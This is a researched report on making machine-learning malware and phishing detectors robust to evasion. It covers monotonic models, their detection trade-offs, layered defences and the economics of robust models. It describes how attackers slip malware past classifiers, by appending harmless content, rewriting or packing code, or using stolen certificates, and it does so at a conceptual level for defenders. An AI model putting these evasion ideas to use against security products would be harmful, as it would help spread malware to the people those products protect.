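Adding features to a file never lowers its score in a monotonic model, so an attacker who can only add features cannot make malware look safer. Suppose a simple model starts every file at -3 and blocks it if the total is above 0. It adds 4 for password-stealing code, 2 for code that interferes with other programs and 4 for hidden contents, so a file with all three scores 7 and is blocked. An ordinary model could also subtract 0.5 for each phrase typical of video games, and an attacker could get the file through by adding 14 of them. A monotonic model would ignore the phrases and still block the file.

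| File | Ordinary model | Monotonic model |
|---|---|---|
| Password stealer that interferes with other programs | 3 | 3 |
| The same file with ten game phrases added | -2 | 3 |
| Genuine game with ten such phrases and copy protection that hides its contents | -4 | 1 |
| Malware whose only suspicious feature is hidden contents | 1 | 1 |

The added phrases get the password stealer past only the ordinary model. But the monotonic model also blocks the genuine game, because it cannot count the game's phrases as evidence that the file is safe. The vendor could raise the threshold to 1 to let the game run, but that would let the last file through too.

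Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this drawback on program files that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They first selected features that attackers could easily change in at most one direction, which left 8 of 13 categories. They kept the library functions a program uses, because an attacker can easily add functions but cannot easily remove one that the malware needs. They left out the internet addresses a program contacts, because those are easy to change. They counted the lack of a trusted digital signature as a sign of malice, because removing a signature is easy but obtaining one from a trusted company is hard.

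At a false-positive rate of about 1%, an ordinary model using all the features detected 74.6% of the malware, and the monotonic model detected 61.9%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points over five test periods. Some of it may come from discarding features rather than from the monotonic constraint, but the researchers did not separate the two effects.

In one test period, a combination that flagged a file if either model did detected 73% of the malware, about as much as the ordinary model alone. The monotonic model detected 56% of the malware, and no added content could hide those files. An attacker could still have hidden the other 17%.

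### Microsoft's use in Defender

Microsoft added monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018, several months before the Cylance bypass, and credits the Berkeley researchers with the idea. It ran them alongside its ordinary models, as Incer and colleagues had done in their tests. It acknowledges that the monotonic models detect less malware overall.

By the time of Microsoft's account, Defender had three monotonic models, and one of them was blocking malware that nothing else caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This figure is hard to interpret without the total number of blocks or the number of false positives. It also does not show how many of the files contained harmless content added to fool a model. Microsoft wrote that its monotonic models were key to preventing the kind of attack used on Cylance, but reported no test with the game text. The claim is still credible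 for those models because it follows from how they work.

### Features that must also be monotonic

Making a model monotonic, so that its score never falls when a feature rises, is not enough if added content can lower the features themselves. For example, if a feature measures the share of a file's text made up of a certain character, an attacker can lower it by adding text without that character. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) reports tests of monotonic models on a standard set of features that includes such shares. A monotonic neural network resisted attacks on 71.5% of the malware it had detected, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

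The monotonic network, which used 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to lower, resisted every attack but was much worse than the ordinary network at telling malware from clean files. The probability that it scored a random malicious file above a random clean one was 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for the ordinary network and 50% for guessing.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared detectors on 224,965 Android apps. They tried five kinds of attack that added harmless code, and none got any malware past a monotonic detector. Monotonicity lowered the detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed malware and false positives, by 20% to 65%. A better design can recover some of that loss.

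The researchers' own design lost the least. For each internal signal, it keeps only the strongest value that any feature produces. An ordinary network adds the values up, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. The researchers' design also reads features that did not exist when the company trained it. Its F1 score was 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the same design without the monotonic constraint and 37.5 for a well-known ordinary network. All three scores are low, partly because the apps were up to three years newer than the first training data.

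### Appended data and rewritten code

A monotonic model stops the attack on Cylance because the original program is still in the file and its suspicious features still count. An attacker may still lower the score by rewriting the program to remove those features, or by encoding it inside another program to hide them, as a team did in the 2020 MLSEC contest. Incer and colleagues treated tools that hide a program's contents as suspicious, but legitimate software also uses them.

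Herzog and colleagues did not test rewriting or removal, and call removing malicious features an open problem. Gimenez and colleagues partly address it for cases where an attacker swaps one Windows function for an equivalent one. If the model counts both functions as a single feature, the swap has no effect. Their software learned which functions to combine from 1,033 altered files. It then resisted attacks on 96% of the malware, with slightly better detection than an ordinary network. But it can learn only from changes it has examples of, a limit shared by retraining on known attacks.

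A monotonic model does not stop attackers from removing suspicious features. This limit matters even more for phishing pages, because attackers control everything on them. In the 2016 study, removing suspicious features was enough to get all 100 pages past Chrome's filter.

Monotonic models can also be applied to logs of what a program does while running, as *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes, so that adding harmless activity to the log cannot lower the score. Rewritten malware usually still has to steal the passwords or encrypt the files, so evidence is harder to remove from a behaviour log than from a file.

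### Layers that can overrule the model

A product's other layers can catch altered malware that its model misses. The most direct evidence is Song and colleagues' test with 30 altered ransomware files, in which two of three complete products blocked files that had passed their scanners. But the other layers must be able to overrule the model. Cylance's product also had signatures and rules, but its model took precedence over them.

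It is hard to predict which layer will catch an altered file. *SLIFER* (2024) tested a series of detectors that starts with checks that need little computation and analyses a program's behaviour only if none of them raises an alarm. Signatures sometimes stopped files with added content better than behavioural analysis did, because the attack left recognisable traces in the bytes. In other cases, the added content changed the file's size, and signatures that relied on that size missed the file.

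Each layer catches more malware but also adds false positives. Incer and colleagues tested a combination in which the monotonic model wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean files, the ordinary model 0.79%, and the two together 1.10%. To keep the total at 1%, a vendor has to set each model to flag fewer files than it would alone. Behavioural analysis also uses more computing power and may let malware start before stopping it.

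Layered detectors probably look stronger in the evidence than they are, because few attacks have been designed to beat all the layers at once. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) notes that the only available way to test a layered detector was to prepare attacks against one model and then try them on the whole system. But the ransomware operator whose laboratory Sophos found was already testing malware on complete products.

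### Decisions on the server and hidden scores

Microsoft argues that a cloud model forces attackers either to skip testing or to test where Microsoft can watch them. This argument holds only if the vendor watches or limits queries, because Kaspersky's team fooled its own network about as often without a copy of the model as with one.

When detection relies on the vendor's servers, customers have to send the vendor data about their files or pages, wait for an answer and stay connected. None of the vendors has published how much protection customers lose when the connection fails, but one product in Song and colleagues' ransomware test detected every file online and blocked none offline.

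Hiding the scores is cheaper and, by Proofpoint's account, does not reduce detection. Security staff may still want scores to decide which alerts to investigate, but a vendor can show the scores in a separate console that outsiders cannot read. Ling and colleagues used verdicts alone to get malware past all five products they tested, so hiding scores only slows an attacker down. Nobody has tested the same product with and without visible scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

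### Features that are cheap to change

BlackBerry removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and Lei and colleagues recommended features tied to a phishing page's appearance or function. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026), Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues calculated how much such changes can achieve. They scored every possible change in 30 features of a phishing site by the effort it takes, with one unit for a change a phisher could make within a day and four for one that takes weeks, such as building up the site's traffic.

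The median cost of the cheapest successful evasion was two units for all four kinds of model tested. Over 80% of the changes in these evasions affected three features. Switching to eight mostly high-cost features left the median at two, because the set still included the site's security certificate, which has a low cost to obtain. Removing some low-cost features may therefore achieve little if an influential one remains.

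Allagan and colleagues conclude that switching to a different model cannot solve the problem while features that are easy to change remain. Their proof assumes that a certain share of pages can already evade each model with one easy change, so it does not rule out a model that depends less on those features. They also changed values in a data table rather than altering working pages.

For malware, the best compromise Gimenez and colleagues found was to use 40 features that are hard to change. With these, an ordinary model called a random forest resisted attacks on 98.5% of the malware, up from 81.0% with the standard set. Its probability of ranking a malicious file above a clean one fell only from 96.2% to 94.6%. That measure covers all thresholds, though, and the loss could be larger at the threshold a product uses, which allows hardly any false positives. The test also used only 200 malicious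 files and stopped each attack after a minute.

A phishing filter that relies mainly on a site's age and traffic would probably hurt new businesses, because an honest shop that opened last week looks much like a phishing site.

### Exceptions for legitimate software

An exception like Cylance's is safer if it depends on something an attacker cannot copy. A file hash meets this condition, but the vendor has to add a new one every time the program is updated. A trusted signature covers later versions too, but criminals can obtain certificates. Microsoft reports that the LockerGoga ransomware of 2019 carried a trusted one. Microsoft's monotonic models therefore ignore certificates.

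Incer and colleagues used a narrower list, trusting only well-known companies that, in their data, had signed at least 100 clean programs and no malicious ones. This would exclude a newly registered shell company, but also most small software developers. It would not help if criminals stole a trusted company's certificate.

A vendor that adopts a monotonic model may need more exceptions, because the model cannot learn that games are usually harmless. The vendor can list and withdraw explicit exceptions, which it cannot do with a learned bias like Cylance's. None of the studies compared different kinds of exceptions, so this advice rests on the Cylance case and reasoning.

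### When a robust model is worth the cost

Edward Raff, who had worked on the 2018 test of four antivirus products, argues with two colleagues in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not pay for a model built to resist attack. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, a share p of all inputs are attacks that always fool it, and a robust model that no attack can fool loses z in accuracy. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when:

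z = A × p

If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. If an attack causes more damage than an ordinary error, it justifies a larger loss of accuracy.

The same reasoning applies to the figures from Incer and colleagues. If added content always fools the ordinary model, replacing it with the monotonic one helps only when more than about 17% of malware contains such content. Running both models helps above about 2%, which may explain why Microsoft kept its ordinary models. The actual share of malware with such content is unknown.

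Raff and his colleagues prefer cheaper measures. A company can require registration to query the model, add handwritten rules, retrain often enough that attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions to estimate how many are attacks. They thought Proofpoint needed no particular remedy because its other layers still worked. For the Shanghai tax office, they suggested registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. That would have made impersonation harder, but the hired account holders in Vietnam could have handed over their keys.

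They considered Cylance an exception and called robust methods "one of the only viable options" there. Antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can get a copy of the product and take it apart, and registration would not stop them. Their estimate that a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train matters less here. Microsoft's first monotonic models were logistic regressions, which take little computing to train, so the main drawback was lower detection.

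The CERT Coordination Center, more pessimistic about the model itself, told developers of security products that machine learning "will remain vulnerable to attacker manipulation" and that they should keep signatures, rules and other traditional methods. Developers can follow this advice and still use a monotonic model, which prevents evasion by added content but not by rewriting. The center also recommended testing models with publicly available attack programs. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but a good result would be weak evidence that a model resists attack, because researchers developed many of the programs for images.
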